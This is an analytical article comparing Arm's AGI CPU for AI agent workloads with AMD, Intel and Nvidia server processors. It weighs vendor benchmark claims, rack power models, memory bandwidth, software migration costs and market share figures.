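Even if CPU work takes a large share of the time, a data center doesn't necessarily need more cores. A program that can use only one core won't finish sooner if it has more available. Extra cores help when many agents compete for them. Raj and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of simultaneous web research tasks from 64 to 128, which was more than the number of cores in either CPU. The summarizing step took about twice as long, while the model's step took about the same time. The CPU had become the bottleneck, as in Arm's drawing. The GPU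 also wastes electricity while it waits, because the H200 draws 142 watts when idle.

The same researchers found that better scheduling could recover much of the loss. Their original setup admitted up to 256 tasks at once to keep the GPU full, but this crowded the CPU. Admitting only 64 increased the work completed by up to 1.7 times on the same hardware. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, a study from September 2026, reached a similar result with a rule that let agents run only as many tools at once as they had cores. With this rule and one more core, an agent that answers questions from documents ran 5.4 times faster. In another test, agents that called software functions slowed down only a little when they lost cores. The study predicted that the rule would slow programming tasks, because they would lose more time in the queue than they saved on the CPU.

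Operators can also run the CPU-heavy and GPU-heavy stages of a job on separate pools of machines. Burke reports that the software company Anyscale needed only an eighth as many GPUs after it did this. The result supports Arm's idea of putting dense CPU racks beside the accelerators, since each pool can grow as its own work requires. It also shows how much the right number of CPUs depends on software that operators are still improving.

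### Signs of a shortage

In early March 2026, before Arm's launch, AMD's chief executive Lisa Su said customers were telling her they had underestimated how many CPUs they would need, according to The Stack. Peddie reported in *If you want to do AI, you need an NPU, right?* that Intel had sold chips it would normally have scrapped. Customers seldom accept substandard processors when they can get good ones, so these sales are stronger evidence of a shortage than any forecast.

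Peddie also described Meta's Graviton agreement with Amazon as a multibillion-dollar deal to run AI agents.

Haas told investors that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had not planned to sell CPUs separately but had said a week earlier that the company's Vera CPU would become a multibillion-dollar business. Nvidia has less reason than Intel or AMD to exaggerate the importance of CPUs because it earns most of its money from accelerators, although it now sells CPUs too.

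Futurum expects the data center CPU market to reach $76.6 billion by 2029, with annual growth rising to 34.9%, faster than it expects for GPUs. Another year at that rate would take the market to about $103 billion. That is in line with Awad's forecast, in an investor session that Arm transcribed, of well over $100 billion by fiscal 2031. Futurum discloses that it does or has done business with companies it writes about, which may include the chipmakers that benefit from such forecasts.

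These figures are evidence of higher demand for CPUs in general, but much weaker evidence for Haas's 120 million cores, because the market would also grow if companies built more data centers with today's mix of chips. Agents are only one cause of the shortage. Cloud companies also buy CPUs for ordinary websites and databases, and the limited supply of wafers and memory would have made processors scarce even if demand had grown more slowly. Training agents adds to demand too, because a model may attempt the same programming task many times, and CPUs run the sandbox for every attempt. Burke counts these sandboxes as a separate use for CPUs.

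### A special CPU for agents?

Arm's second claim is that agents need CPUs with a different design. Writing for Arm in May 2026, Bhattacharjee argued in *The agentic inflection point* that agents demand "a new class of infrastructure". Awad was more specific at the launch. According to Briefly's *Arm says AI agents need a new CPU. Intel doesn't buy it*, he said that x86 processors weren't designed to run agents and that their older features waste silicon and power. He also criticized chips that briefly raise their clock speed, arguing that agents run continuously and a processor can't sustain the higher speed for long.

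Kevork Kechichian, who runs Intel's data center business and used to be a vice president at Arm, doubted there was real demand for specialized agent processors, according to Noqta's *Arm Unveils 136-Core AGI CPU, Its First Production Chip* (2026). Wccftech's *Intel Isn’t Impressed By ARM’s AGI CPU* adds that he did not consider the chip a threat to Intel. He also rejected Arm's explanation for leaving out simultaneous multithreading, saying that "if they had the option, they would have put it in."

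Arm started from its Neoverse V3 core, which it had announced by February 2024. The Next Platform reports that Arm chose this core to get the Meta project moving quickly. The core already ran one thread at a time, so Arm didn't remove multithreading for the sake of agents. Haas also told investors that customers had pulled Arm towards making a chip "before the agentic stuff took off".

Awad objects to multithreading because two threads on one core have to share its memory bandwidth. He said agents work best with four to six gigabytes a second per core. The tests by Raj and colleagues gave mixed results. When they doubled the number of programming tasks from 64 to 128, running code took 1.53 times as long on the Xeon, which supports multithreading, and 1.94 times as long on Grace, which doesn't. For summarizing web pages, Grace held up slightly better. The two chips differ in many other ways,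 so multithreading may not explain either result.

The Register asked Awad at the launch why Intel's Sierra Forest and Clearwater Forest wouldn't suit agents just as well, since they also lack multithreading. Awad answered that Intel had packed in as many cores as possible without giving them enough memory bandwidth, and that the cores were slower. Clearwater Forest has 288 cores and 12 memory channels, the same number of channels as the AGI CPU. With equally fast memory, each Intel core would get 2.9 gigabytes a second, less than half what each Arm core gets and below Awad's range. Kechichian himself recommends Clearwater Forest mainly for processing network traffic.

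But the range of four to six gigabytes comes from Arm, and researchers have only begun to test how much bandwidth agents need. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (November 2026) lists memory bandwidth among the features that earlier research on agents had covered only partly or not at all. Slower cores also need less data, so the bandwidth needed per core can vary between chips.

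Even if Awad is right about bandwidth, his argument would rule out only some existing processors. The Register's *There's no such thing as an agentic CPU* describes the AGI CPU as a standard Neoverse V3 processor without the features that agents are unlikely to need. It points out that Amazon sells its Graviton5, which has 192 of the same cores, as a general-purpose processor. Awad made a similar point when an analyst asked how developers would adapt their software. He said that programs tuned for the Arm-based processors at Amazon, Google or Microsoft would "just work" on the AGI CPU, because it has the same core design and on-chip network.

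Companies that sell CPUs for agents also disagree about how to design them. Nvidia's Vera, which it advertises as the first processor built for agents, has 88 cores with a form of multithreading. Arm's has 136 cores and no multithreading. Intel and the accelerator company SambaNova use an ordinary Xeon 6 to coordinate agents and to compile and check their code, according to All About Industries' *Why GPU-Only Systems Are No Longer Sufficient for Autonomous AI Agents*.

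Ravi Malhotra, who heads solutions architecture in Arm's cloud AI business, said in October that agents differ too much for a single processor design to suit them all (陶, 2026, *智能体AI重写CPU考卷*). Programming agents spend a long time compiling and testing code, so they need fast cores, and each core may be able to handle only one or two of them. Personal assistants perform many brief operations, such as opening a web page, so a core can serve more of them and total throughput matters more. Malhotra advised customers to work out which kind of agent they run before they choose a processor. Companies choose processors for databases and websites the same way, and this approach lets Intel and AMD compete for the same orders with their existing chips.

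## How does it compare with Intel's and AMD's processors?

Arm claims that a rack of AGI CPUs does about twice the work of a rack of x86 servers. The claim is plausible but probably somewhat overstated for the AMD processor Arm chose for comparison, which went on sale in 2024. AMD's next processors could remove most of that lead, and AMD planned to start shipping them in late 2026, shortly before Arm's first commercial deliveries.

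### The launch estimates

In March, Arm advertised more than twice the performance per rack of x86 and savings of up to $10 billion in capital spending per gigawatt of data center. It marked both figures as estimates in a footnote. Arm attributed the performance figure to more usable threads per rack and more work per thread.

The trade site XPU.pub pointed to power as a simpler reason. AMD rates its 128-core EPYC 9755 at 500 watts, so five 300-watt Arm chips fit in the power budget of three EPYCs. That alone gives Arm 1.67 times as many chips. To double the work per rack, each Arm chip must also do 20% more work than each EPYC. XPU.pub noted that the previous generations of Neoverse and AMD processors had performed about equally on average, so Arm needed its newer core to do better than that.

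The $10 billion saving is harder to explain. At about $2,000 for a comparable x86 chip, even the 120 million cores in Haas's forecast would cost only about $1.8 billion. Cheaper processors therefore can't account for the saving, which would have to come from buying fewer servers and racks.

Suppose x86 needed twice as many racks for the same work. Matching 120 million Arm cores would then take 14,700 extra racks, and each would have to cost about $680,000 for the saving from using Arm to reach $10 billion. Memory prices might make racks that expensive. But the x86 racks would together draw up to 1.06 gigawatts, more than the whole site has, even without any accelerators. With 30 million cores, Haas's figure for today's data centers, the same calculation gives a saving of $2.5 billion.

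### The October tests

Arm followed up with test results in October 2026. Uko (2026), in *Arm claims AGI CPU delivers double the performance per rack*, reported that Arm had developed a new evaluation method with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI. All three have some stake in Arm's technology, since Meta helped develop the AGI CPU, OpenAI plans to use it, and Fujitsu designs its own Arm-based processors. But Meta and OpenAI also run many x86 servers, and would gain little from a method that led them to buy the wrong chip.

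The method combines component tests, which measure one piece of software at a time, such as a web server or a database, with end-to-end tests, which run a whole agent task. Both are needed because component results can't show how the pieces behave together. According to 陶, the method also balances total throughput against response times. An operator can usually get more work out of a processor by assigning more agents to each core, but eventually each agent becomes too slow for the customer.

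The analyst firm Signal65 used the method in a report comparing the AGI CPU with the EPYC 9755. 彦秋 recounted that Malhotra of Arm emphasized that the report was independent and verified by a third party. However, Signal65 ran no hardware tests for it, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Arm bemutatta új AGI CPU-ját* (2026). An analyst reviewing someone else's results can catch a faulty calculation or an unreasonable assumption, but is less likely to notice that the rival's server was poorly configured.

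Signal65 does run its own tests on other occasions. For *Improving AI Inference with AMD EPYC Host CPUs* (February 2026), it tested two nearly identical servers with the same GPUs, one with AMD processors and one with Intel's. Shrout, who runs Signal65 and used to lead technical marketing at Intel, had written after Arm's launch that Arm's claims needed third-party validation, which the October report only partly provided.

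Across the seven workloads, the AGI CPU averaged about 20% more work per chip than the EPYC 9755 and 1.99 times as much per rack. 陶 gives the rack results by category:

| Category | Examples | AGI CPU's work per rack, EPYC 9755 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | Operations that an agent requests | 1.7 |
| Reasoning and planning | Vector databases, caches | 2.2 |
| End-to-end agent tasks | Programming | 2.0 |
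| All seven workloads | | 1.99 |

The results behind the averages vary widely. HardverFokusz.hu gives per-chip results for four of the workloads. This small Hungarian site gets the chip's launch date wrong, but its averages and server counts agree with other reports. The last column below is each result multiplied by the number of servers in Arm's rack model, which the next part explains.

| Workload | What it does | Per chip, against EPYC 9755 | Calculated per rack, EPYC 9755 = 1 |
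|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | Classifies text | 97% faster | 3.2–3.5 |
| SWE-bench | Agents fix bugs in real software | 13% faster | 1.8–2.0 |
| Milvus | Searches a vector database for similar items | 5% slower | 1.5–1.7 |
| MySQL | Runs a conventional database | 12% slower | 1.4–1.6 |

The fastText result raises the average considerably. Without it, the other six workloads average a lead of only 7% to 10% per chip, depending on how Arm combined the results. For a company that mainly runs databases, the AGI CPU would be slightly slower per chip than a two-year-old AMD processor. The 13% lead on SWE-bench is probably the most useful figure for judging Arm's case, because programming agents are so common.

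Arm's claim that its CPU creates a sandbox in up to 45% less time comes from a separate comparison with another AMD processor, the 192-core EPYC 9965. Arm tested sandboxes started from scratch, sandboxes prepared in advance, and cores running several sandboxes at once, and 45% was the best result.

### How 20% becomes double

Arm prefers to measure performance by the rack because operators have a fixed amount of power, cooling and space. Its model uses an air-cooled rack limited to 24 kilowatts. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Arm AGI CPU crushes AMD in new agentic AI benchmark* that up to 23 Arm servers fit in this rack. HardverFokusz.hu gives a range of 21 to 23, compared with 13 AMD servers that draw 1,700 watts each.

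| | AGI CPU | EPYC 9755 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in a 24 kW rack | 21–23 | 13 |
| Power per server | At most 1,040–1,140 W (calculated) | 1,700 W |
| Number of servers, relative to AMD | 1.6–1.8 | 1 |
| Average work per chip, relative to AMD | About 1.2 | 1 |
| Average work per rack, relative to AMD | 1.9–2.1 | 1 |

So most of the advantage comes from fitting more servers into the rack, and only a little from faster chips. Even on MySQL, where the Arm chip is slower, Arm's rack is at least 40% ahead in the model.

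Arm measured the processors' speed and the time needed to create sandboxes. It modeled the rack results by multiplying measured performance by the number of servers that should fit in a rack. This method doesn't require building a full rack, and a real one may perform differently. Processors often draw less than their rated power, and operators leave some capacity unused in case demand rises suddenly.

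The model's assumptions also seem less favorable to the AMD servers. At 1,700 watts, each probably has two processors, as in Arm's reference server. The two EPYCs account for 1,000 watts, leaving 700 for memory, fans, network cards and power-supply losses. In the Arm server, two AGI CPUs account for 600 watts, leaving at most about 540 for everything else. Some difference is reasonable because hotter processors need more cooling. But if the other parts drew the same power in both servers, 15 or 16 AMD servers would fit, and Arm's average lead would fall to about 1.7.

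Arm's point about usable threads also depends on how threads are counted. If each server has two processors, Arm's rack has between 5,712 and 6,256 cores, each running one thread. The AMD rack has 3,328 cores, each of which can run two threads, for a total of 6,656. Arm has more usable threads only if the second thread on each AMD core counts as less than a full one, which is Awad's argument against multithreading.

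Because Arm's rack holds more servers, filling every memory channel takes 504 to 552 modules, compared with 312 in AMD's. The AMD rack might be the better choice for a buyer that can get enough electricity but not enough memory. Power is the main constraint for many AI data centers, so Arm has good reason to measure by the rack, but operators with spare power would care more about the price of a complete server.

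### AMD's tests give a different answer

AMD published its own comparison in July, three months before Arm published its results. AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) divides an agent's work into stages and tests the ones that run on a CPU. It includes Amazon's Graviton5, which has the same type of core as the AGI CPU, but not the AGI CPU itself. The table rescales the published results so that the EPYC 9755 equals 1.

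| Stage of the agent's work | Intel Xeon 6980P | Amazon Graviton5 | AMD EPYC 9965 | AMD EPYC 9996 (Venice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling web requests | 0.57 | 0.86 | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| Preparing context and planning | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 2.21 |
| Searching for similar items | 0.86 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 2.04 |
| Business databases | 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.52 | 2.38 |
| Short-lived tools | 0.77 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.92 |
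| Average | 0.74 | 0.79 | 1.34 | 2.01 |

The test of short-lived tools is the closest to what Arm says agents need. AMD recorded the commands that AI models issued while completing tasks, then replayed them exactly on each processor. The tasks covered programming, compression, security, image editing and reading documents. AMD ran all of them at once and kept adding sessions until the processor could handle no more. Even in AMD's own tests, Graviton5 was 8% ahead of the EPYC 9755 on short-lived tools and 17% ahead on databases.

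Similarity search lowered Graviton5's average. Across the other four stages, Graviton5 and the EPYC 9755 are almost level on average. But Graviton5 has 192 cores, compared with the AGI CPU's 136. If performance rose in proportion to the number of cores, the AGI CPU would do about 30% less work than the EPYC 9755 in those four stages, whereas in Arm's tests it was 20% ahead.

That is a crude estimate. The AGI CPU has more memory bandwidth per core and may run at a higher clock speed. AMD also rented Graviton5 from Amazon and left its settings unchanged, but could adjust the AMD and Intel machines. These differences could narrow the gap but probably don't explain all of it. The two companies chose different programs, and that choice affects the result about as much as the processor does.

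Compiler settings can affect the results too. A compiler can produce code that runs on any processor with a given instruction set, or code tuned for one model. Tuned code may run much faster, especially when it uses vector instructions, which perform the same calculation on many numbers at once. AMD lists the software versions, memory speeds and power settings it used, but not the compiler options. Its document-reading test also used zentorch, an AMD library that speeds up AI models on AMD processors. Unless both sides use comparable settings, a reader can't tell how much of a lead comes from the chip and how much from the software.

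AMD also compares processors by the rack. Digital Terminal's *AMD EPYC Outpaces Rivals in New Agentic AI Infrastructure Benchmark* reports an AMD model of a 100-kilowatt rack in which the EPYC 9965 does about 1.6 times as much work as Intel's Xeon 6980P and more than twice as much as Nvidia's Arm-based Vera. Like Arm, AMD modeled the rack rather than testing one, and each company found its own processor ahead.

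Arm, AMD and Intel each have their own agent benchmarks, which use different programs and combine the scores differently. Malhotra told 彦秋 that Arm was offering a starting point, not an industry standard, and that a new benchmark appears almost every week or two. Independent reviewers have begun work on alternatives. *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* (Roach, 2026) describes an attempt by Tom's Hardware to measure agent throughput without involving a GPU. Reviewers can't buy an AGI CPU yet, so an independent test may have to wait until 2027.

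### Venice and Intel's newer chips

AMD launched the EPYC 9755's family in October 2024, so the chip will be more than two years old when Arm makes its first commercial deliveries. Arm couldn't easily have tested an unreleased AMD processor, but it could have used the EPYC 9965 for all seven workloads, as it did for sandboxes. AMD rates both chips at 500 watts, and in its tests the 9965 does 34% more work than the 9755. That would cut Arm's lead per rack from 1.99 times to about 1.5 times.

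The successor, Venice (officially the EPYC 9006 family), is a much bigger threat to Arm's claim. Its largest version has 256 cores, 512 threads and 16 memory channels. TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* also quotes AMD's slogan for it, "most agents per watt, per dollar, per rack". AMD (2026) estimates that Venice is 1.8 times as fast as its predecessor on a standard test of general-purpose computing. In AMD's agent tests, it did twice the work of the EPYC 9755 at 600 watts.

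Replacing the 9755 with Venice in Arm's rack model gives a rough comparison. Two Venice chips would raise an AMD server's power from 1,700 to about 1,900 watts, so 12 servers would fit in the rack. If the extra memory modules used a little more power, only 11 would fit.

| Processor | Rated power | Servers in a 24 kW rack | Work per rack, EPYC 9755 = 1 | Whose performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
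| EPYC 9755 | 500 W | 13 | 1.0 | Baseline |
| EPYC 9965 | 500 W | 13 | 1.3 | AMD |
| EPYC 9996 (Venice) | 600 W | 11–12 | 1.7–1.9 | AMD |
| AGI CPU | 300 W | 21–23 | 2.0 | Arm |

Arm would still be ahead, but by roughly 5% to 20%. This calculation accepts Arm's figures for the AGI CPU and keeps the 700 watts that its model seems to allow for the other parts of an AMD server. The comparison combines tests with different programs, so neither company could rely on such a small difference. Venice's range reaches 1.9, against Arm's 2.0, and a different workload could reverse the order.

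Venice also weakens Awad's argument about memory bandwidth. With the fastest modules it supports, its 16 channels provide about 1.6 terabytes a second. Each of its 256 cores gets 6.4 gigabytes a second, slightly more than each core gets in the largest AGI CPU. With ordinary DDR5-8000 modules, each core gets 4 gigabytes a second, which is within the four to six that Awad recommends for agents.

AMD began increasing production of Venice in May, according to TechFinitive's *AMD lays out EPYC 9006 plans* (2026). Under the July schedule in Digital Citizen's *AMD EPYC Venice Launches With Up to 256 Zen 6 Cores*, the main version starts shipping in late 2026. AMD planned to add other versions during 2027, including Verano, which uses low-power memory and manages accelerators. HardverFokusz.hu listed an October announcement of Helion, a complete AMD rack built around the same generation of cores.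 Arm's second chip may not arrive in volume until 2028, so the AGI CPU could be competing with the whole Venice family before its successor is available in volume.

How Arm's chip compares with Intel's is less clear, because the main comparisons use older Intel products. The 2024 Xeon 6980P did 26% less work than the EPYC 9755 in AMD's tests. Both are 500-watt processors, so Arm's lead over this Intel chip should be larger than its lead over AMD. Clearwater Forest, which has many smaller cores, might do better on power but has much less memory bandwidth per core than Arm's chip. Diamond Rapids, Intel's next processor with larger, faster cores, was due to move to 16 memory channels, like Venice. Neither of these Intel chips appears in AMD's July results or the reported results of Arm's October tests, so there is little evidence yet that the AGI CPU does twice the work of Intel's current or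 forthcoming chips.

### The cost of leaving x86

A customer that moves from Intel to AMD can usually run its programs unchanged. ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* reports AMD's claim that one of the world's 2,000 largest companies makes this switch every week. Moving to Arm takes more work, and how much depends on the program.

Programs in Python or Java often need few changes, because another program on the server translates them into processor instructions, and it already has Arm versions. For a program in C or C++, engineers have to recompile both the program and every library it uses, and rewrite any parts that contain handwritten x86 instructions. Such instructions are common in video, encryption and database software.

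Some faults in programs moved from x86 to Arm appear only when the program runs. When one core writes several values to memory, x86 ensures that other cores see those writes in order, while Arm gives the processor more freedom to reorder them. A program with a synchronization mistake can therefore run correctly on x86 for years and then fail occasionally on Arm. Testing for this takes time because the fault may appear only under heavy load.

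A program can also run correctly but slowly. In AMD's similarity-search test, Graviton5 did about a third as much work as the EPYC 9755. In Arm's test of Milvus, which also searches for similar items, the AGI CPU was 5% behind the same AMD chip, despite having fewer cores than Graviton5. Both Arm-based chips use the same type of core, so that can't explain the difference. How well each program used vector instructions may partly explain it. A buyer would have to test its own software to know which result to expect.

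Most of this cost is the same whether a company runs the program on ten servers or ten thousand. Suppose moving a program takes $500,000 of engineers' time and each Arm server saves $2,000 over its life. The company breaks even at 250 servers. A hyperscaler can recover the cost on a single large service, but a bank with hundreds of old programs, each on a few servers, may never recover it. During the move, a company also has to build, test and support two versions of each program.

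Amazon, Google and Microsoft have already made this investment for many of their services, and so have customers that rent Graviton, Axion or Cobalt servers. Arm hopes to benefit from their work, and its product brief calls the AGI CPU "a perfect solution" for companies that already run software on Arm in the cloud and want similar servers in their own data centers. Software companies including Red Hat, SUSE, MongoDB, Redis and VMware provided supporting statements for the launch. Because their products are available on Arm, customers have less software to move themselves, though a supporting statement doesn't guarantee that every product or feature works.

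Haas concedes that companies with older on-premises software will stay with x86. Companies whose suppliers support a program only on x86 will mostly stay too. Some business software is also priced per core, which makes it more expensive to run on a design that gets its performance from many small cores. AMD uses these concerns in its marketing, listing software compatibility alongside power and cooling as a limit on what customers can install.

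New AI companies can adopt Arm fairly easily, because they have little old software and much of the code that agents write is in Python. But an agent that repairs a company's existing x86 program generally has to compile and test it in a sandbox on an x86 server, because emulating x86 on Arm is slow. Coding agents could increase demand for x86 servers as well as Arm servers.

The shortage of x86 processors may persuade some buyers to pay for a move to Arm that they would otherwise postpone. *Arm vs x86 CPUs for agentic AI infrastructure*, a customer guide from the software company SoftwareSeni, describes x86 as more mature but in short supply. Arm's processors are in short supply too, so it can't take full advantage of the shortage.

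### Half of hyperscalers, a tenth of the market

Arm says its technology's share at the top hyperscalers rose from 15% in 2024 to over 50% in 2025, and expects it to exceed 60% by the end of 2026. The research firm TrendForce puts Arm at just over 10% of the whole server processor market in 2025. The two figures cover different groups of buyers and probably count different things.

| Source | What it covers | Period | Arm-based share |
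|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Top hyperscalers | 2024 | 15% |
| Arm | Top hyperscalers | 2025 | Over 50% |
| Arm's forecast | Top hyperscalers | End of 2026 | Over 60% |
| TrendForce | All server processors | 2025 | Just over 10% |
| IDC | Servers with accelerators | 2026 report | Larger than x86's |

According to 彦秋, Arm defines its share as the portion of computing power shipped to leading hyperscalers during the year, and that share was nearly 50% in 2025. This excludes servers the hyperscalers had already installed. If a hyperscaler bought the same amount of computing power every year for five years, with an Arm share of 15% in the first four and 50% in the last, Arm would account for 22% of what it had installed. "Computing power" may mean cores or some measure of performance rather than the number of processors.

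Arm's figure is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's if both count processors. If half of the top hyperscalers' new processors were Arm-based and nobody else bought any Arm processors, a 10% share of the whole market would mean those hyperscalers bought only a fifth of the world's server processors. That seems low for the companies that run the largest data centers. TrendForce's figure is the better guide to how often server buyers as a whole choose Arm, while Arm's is more useful for seeing how quickly its largest customers are changing.

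According to 彦秋, the research firm IDC found that Arm had overtaken x86 in servers with accelerators. Takahashi (2026), in *Arm unleashes new agentic AI designs*, credits Nvidia for this lead. Customers choose Nvidia's systems mainly for the GPUs, so these sales are weak evidence that they would choose an Arm processor on its own.

AMD claims 46% of server revenue. That can't be compared directly with TrendForce's unit shares, because a company that sells more expensive processors earns a larger share of revenue than of units. Arm's 2025 market share figures reflect chips that hyperscalers build for themselves and chips that other licensees sell, not the AGI CPU. Arm's success so far gives it a large base of compatible software, but it also means many of the easiest customers to win already have an Arm-based processor.

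## How does it compare with the chips of Arm's own licensees?

Nvidia's Vera is the AGI CPU's closest Arm-based rival. Vera has fewer cores but more memory bandwidth, and Nvidia started shipping it months before Arm's first commercial deliveries are due. Six of the twelve companies named as adopting the AGI CPU are also using Vera or considering it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Arm less directly, because they rent out their processors instead of selling them.

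| | AGI CPU | Nvidia Vera | Amazon Graviton5, Google Axion, Microsoft Cobalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed the cores | Arm | Nvidia | Arm |
| Cores | Up to 136 | 88 | 192 in Graviton5 |
| Threads per core | 1 | 2 | 1 in Graviton5 |
| Memory | DDR5, up to 845 GB/s | LPDDR5X, up to 1,200 GB/s | Chosen by the cloud company |
| Bandwidth per core | 6.2 GB/s | 13.6 GB/s | Depends on the memory chosen |
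| Link to accelerators | PCIe 6.0, any brand | NVLink-C2C, Nvidia's own | Chosen by the cloud company |
| How customers get it | Buy a server, or rent from a cloud company that has bought the chip | Buy a server, or rent from a cloud company that has bought the chip | Rent only |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each combine Arm's cores with their own memory controllers and connections. A customer who rents one of these chips has to accept those choices, while a company that buys an AGI CPU server can choose its own memory and accelerators.

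### Nvidia's Vera

Nvidia designed Vera's cores, called Olympus, and describes Vera as its first fully custom data center CPU. The cores run version 9.2 of Arm's instruction set, according to TechSpot, so software compiled for other Arm servers should generally run on them. But Nvidia no longer needs Arm's core designs for its main server processor. The AGI CPU, by contrast, uses the same type of core as Graviton5.

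Vera uses LPDDR5X, a low-power memory first developed for phones and laptops. Nvidia (2026) puts its bandwidth at up to 1.2 terabytes a second, 42% more than the AGI CPU gets from the fastest memory it supports. Vera also has fewer cores, so each gets more than twice as much bandwidth. But it comes with less memory, about 1.6 TB per processor in Nvidia's CPU racks, while an AGI CPU can have 3 TB at full speed or 6 TB at reduced speed. A climate model that constantly reads through large grids of numbers would benefit from Vera's bandwidth, while a database that has to keep all its records in memory might run better on Arm's chip.

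Each Vera core runs two threads, using a method that Nvidia calls spatial multithreading. The name suggests that Nvidia divides the core's circuits between the threads, whereas in ordinary simultaneous multithreading both threads compete for the same circuits. A fixed division would make each thread's speed more predictable, which was Arm's aim in deciding against multithreading. But each thread would still have fewer circuits than if it had the core to itself.

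Awad's objection about shared memory bandwidth is a weak argument against Vera. With both threads busy on every core, each Vera thread gets 6.8 gigabytes a second. That is slightly more than each core gets in the 136-core AGI CPU, and more than the four to six gigabytes a second that Awad recommends for agents.

Vera's other advantage is its connection to Nvidia's accelerators. NVLink-C2C carries up to 1.8 terabytes a second between the CPU and GPUs, and it is coherent, so each processor can use the other's memory without software copying data between them. An accelerator on 16 of the AGI CPU's PCIe lanes gets about 128 gigabytes a second in each direction. Even if Nvidia's figure adds both directions together and two GPUs share the link, each GPU would get about 450 gigabytes a second each way, 3.5 times as much. The faster link helps when a model's data doesn't fit in the GPU's own memory,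 which can happen when an agent works on a long task.

The link matters much less when Vera runs agents' tools in a separate rack, which is the main job Arm promotes the AGI CPU for. In that setup, the CPUs exchange commands and results with the accelerators over a network. In November 2026, Nvidia announced a liquid-cooled rack of this kind for scientific computing, with 192 Vera chips and no GPUs.

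| | Vera rack | AGI CPU rack, intermediate | AGI CPU rack, largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 192 | 128 | 336 |
| Cores | 16,896 | 17,408 | 45,696 |
| Threads | 33,792 | 17,408 | 45,696 |
| Combined memory bandwidth | 230 TB/s | 108 TB/s | 284 TB/s |

The Vera rack has about as many cores as the intermediate design for Arm's chip, but twice the threads and memory bandwidth. Arm's largest design has far more cores than either, but it needs 200 kilowatts of power.

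These totals don't show which rack does more work, and neither company has published a direct comparison. Nvidia claims that Vera completes tasks 1.8 times as fast as x86 processors. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, attributed this figure to "the spec benchmark", probably a general processor test from the industry group SPEC. Nvidia also says that Phoronix, which offers open-source benchmarks, found Vera the fastest overall across tasks including compiling code and running databases.

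AMD's rack model gave the opposite result, with the EPYC 9965 doing more than twice as much work as Vera. Both results could be right if Vera finishes each task sooner while the AMD chip, with 192 cores, completes more tasks in total. In that case, Vera would suit agents that spend a long time waiting for one program to finish, and the AGI CPU might do better with large numbers of small jobs.

### Standard memory and any accelerator

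Arm competes with Vera mainly on compatibility. ITPro's *Arm's new CPU represents a major shift for the AI data center* argues that DDR5 memory and CXL support let the AGI CPU work with a much wider range of hardware than Vera, which Nvidia optimized for its own systems.

Most current servers use DDR5 modules, so data center operators already know how to buy, test and replace them. Technicians can also replace Vera's compact modules, but far fewer servers use that type. Choosing DDR5 modules doesn't protect buyers from the memory shortage, because other server makers want them too.

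CXL could eventually let several servers share one pool of memory. Burke points to a new Marvell switch with 260 lanes that could connect AGI CPUs to such a pool. An operator could then assign more memory to whichever server needed it, without installing the maximum in every machine. Burke cautions that the benefit depends on how quickly the CXL 3.0 products around the chip mature.

Being able to choose the accelerator is more useful today. Meta wants to run the AGI CPU alongside its own MTIA accelerators, which can't use Vera's fast link to Nvidia GPUs. Positron and Rebellions also have their own accelerators to connect. But AMD's and Intel's server processors also use standard memory and connect to any accelerator through PCIe, so compatibility gives these customers a reason to choose Arm's chip over Nvidia's but not over x86 chips.

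Arm has an advantage over both Nvidia and the x86 companies. Awad noted that programs tuned for the cloud companies' Arm-based chips will work unchanged on the AGI CPU. They should run on Vera too, but code tuned for Arm's cores may not run as fast as possible on Nvidia's.

### How many Vera chips is Nvidia selling?

Until 2026, Nvidia sold its CPUs mainly as parts of larger AI systems. In January of that year, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company would offer its Vera CPU separately. Nvidia launched the chip on March 16, eight days before Arm announced the AGI CPU, and named Alibaba, ByteDance, Meta and Oracle among the companies working to deploy it (Nvidia, 2026).

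By the end of May, Nvidia had Vera in full production and a much longer list of interested companies. The list included OpenAI, Anthropic, the New York Stock Exchange and cloud companies such as Cloudflare and CoreWeave. Like Arm's launch partners, they weren't all equally committed. Anthropic was still evaluating the chip, while the exchange, which processes more than 1.1 trillion messages a day, said it would use Vera to expand its capacity.

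In August, Kress said chips were already shipping to Oracle and to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and that Amazon would start receiving them that quarter. DKRZ, a German climate research center, has since chosen Vera for its next supercomputer. These are firmer commitments than most of Arm's named customers have made in public.

Nvidia hasn't published sales figures for standalone Vera chips. Kress told investors earlier in the year that Nvidia expected nearly $20 billion in CPU revenue. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia later clarified that this total covers both Vera and the older Grace, whether sold separately or inside its AI systems. Customers who buy a complete system choose it mainly for the GPUs, so the $20 billion greatly overstates how much of the market was open to Arm.

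Even a small share of that total would be large by Arm's standards. If chips sold separately made up a tenth of it, Nvidia would sell $2 billion worth in one year, as much as AGI CPU customers had asked for across two fiscal years. Kress also expected CPU revenue to more than double in the year to January 2028. That would take it from $20 billion to more than $40 billion, over half of what Futurum expects the whole data center CPU market to be worth in 2029. Either Futurum's forecast is too low or the two companies count CPU revenue differently. Nvidia has to decide how much of a complete system's price to attribute to the CPUs inside it.

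Nvidia is also better placed to secure parts. Nvidia said its data center business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to October. The $2 billion of demand for Arm's chip is less than 2% of that. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reported that Nvidia's supply agreements extend through the end of the decade. In July, Arm had secured capacity for only its first $1 billion of sales.

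But Nvidia can't meet demand either. In August it expected supply to limit its sales until at least January 2028. Companies that can't get enough Vera chips may therefore order AGI CPUs as well, in which case Arm's sales wouldn't reduce Nvidia's. The two would compete more directly for customers once supply improved.

### Processors that customers can only rent

Arm never competes with Graviton, Axion or Cobalt when an enterprise wants servers for its own building. But the enterprise could rent Graviton capacity instead of buying servers, and then it wouldn't have to find the chips, memory and electricity itself.

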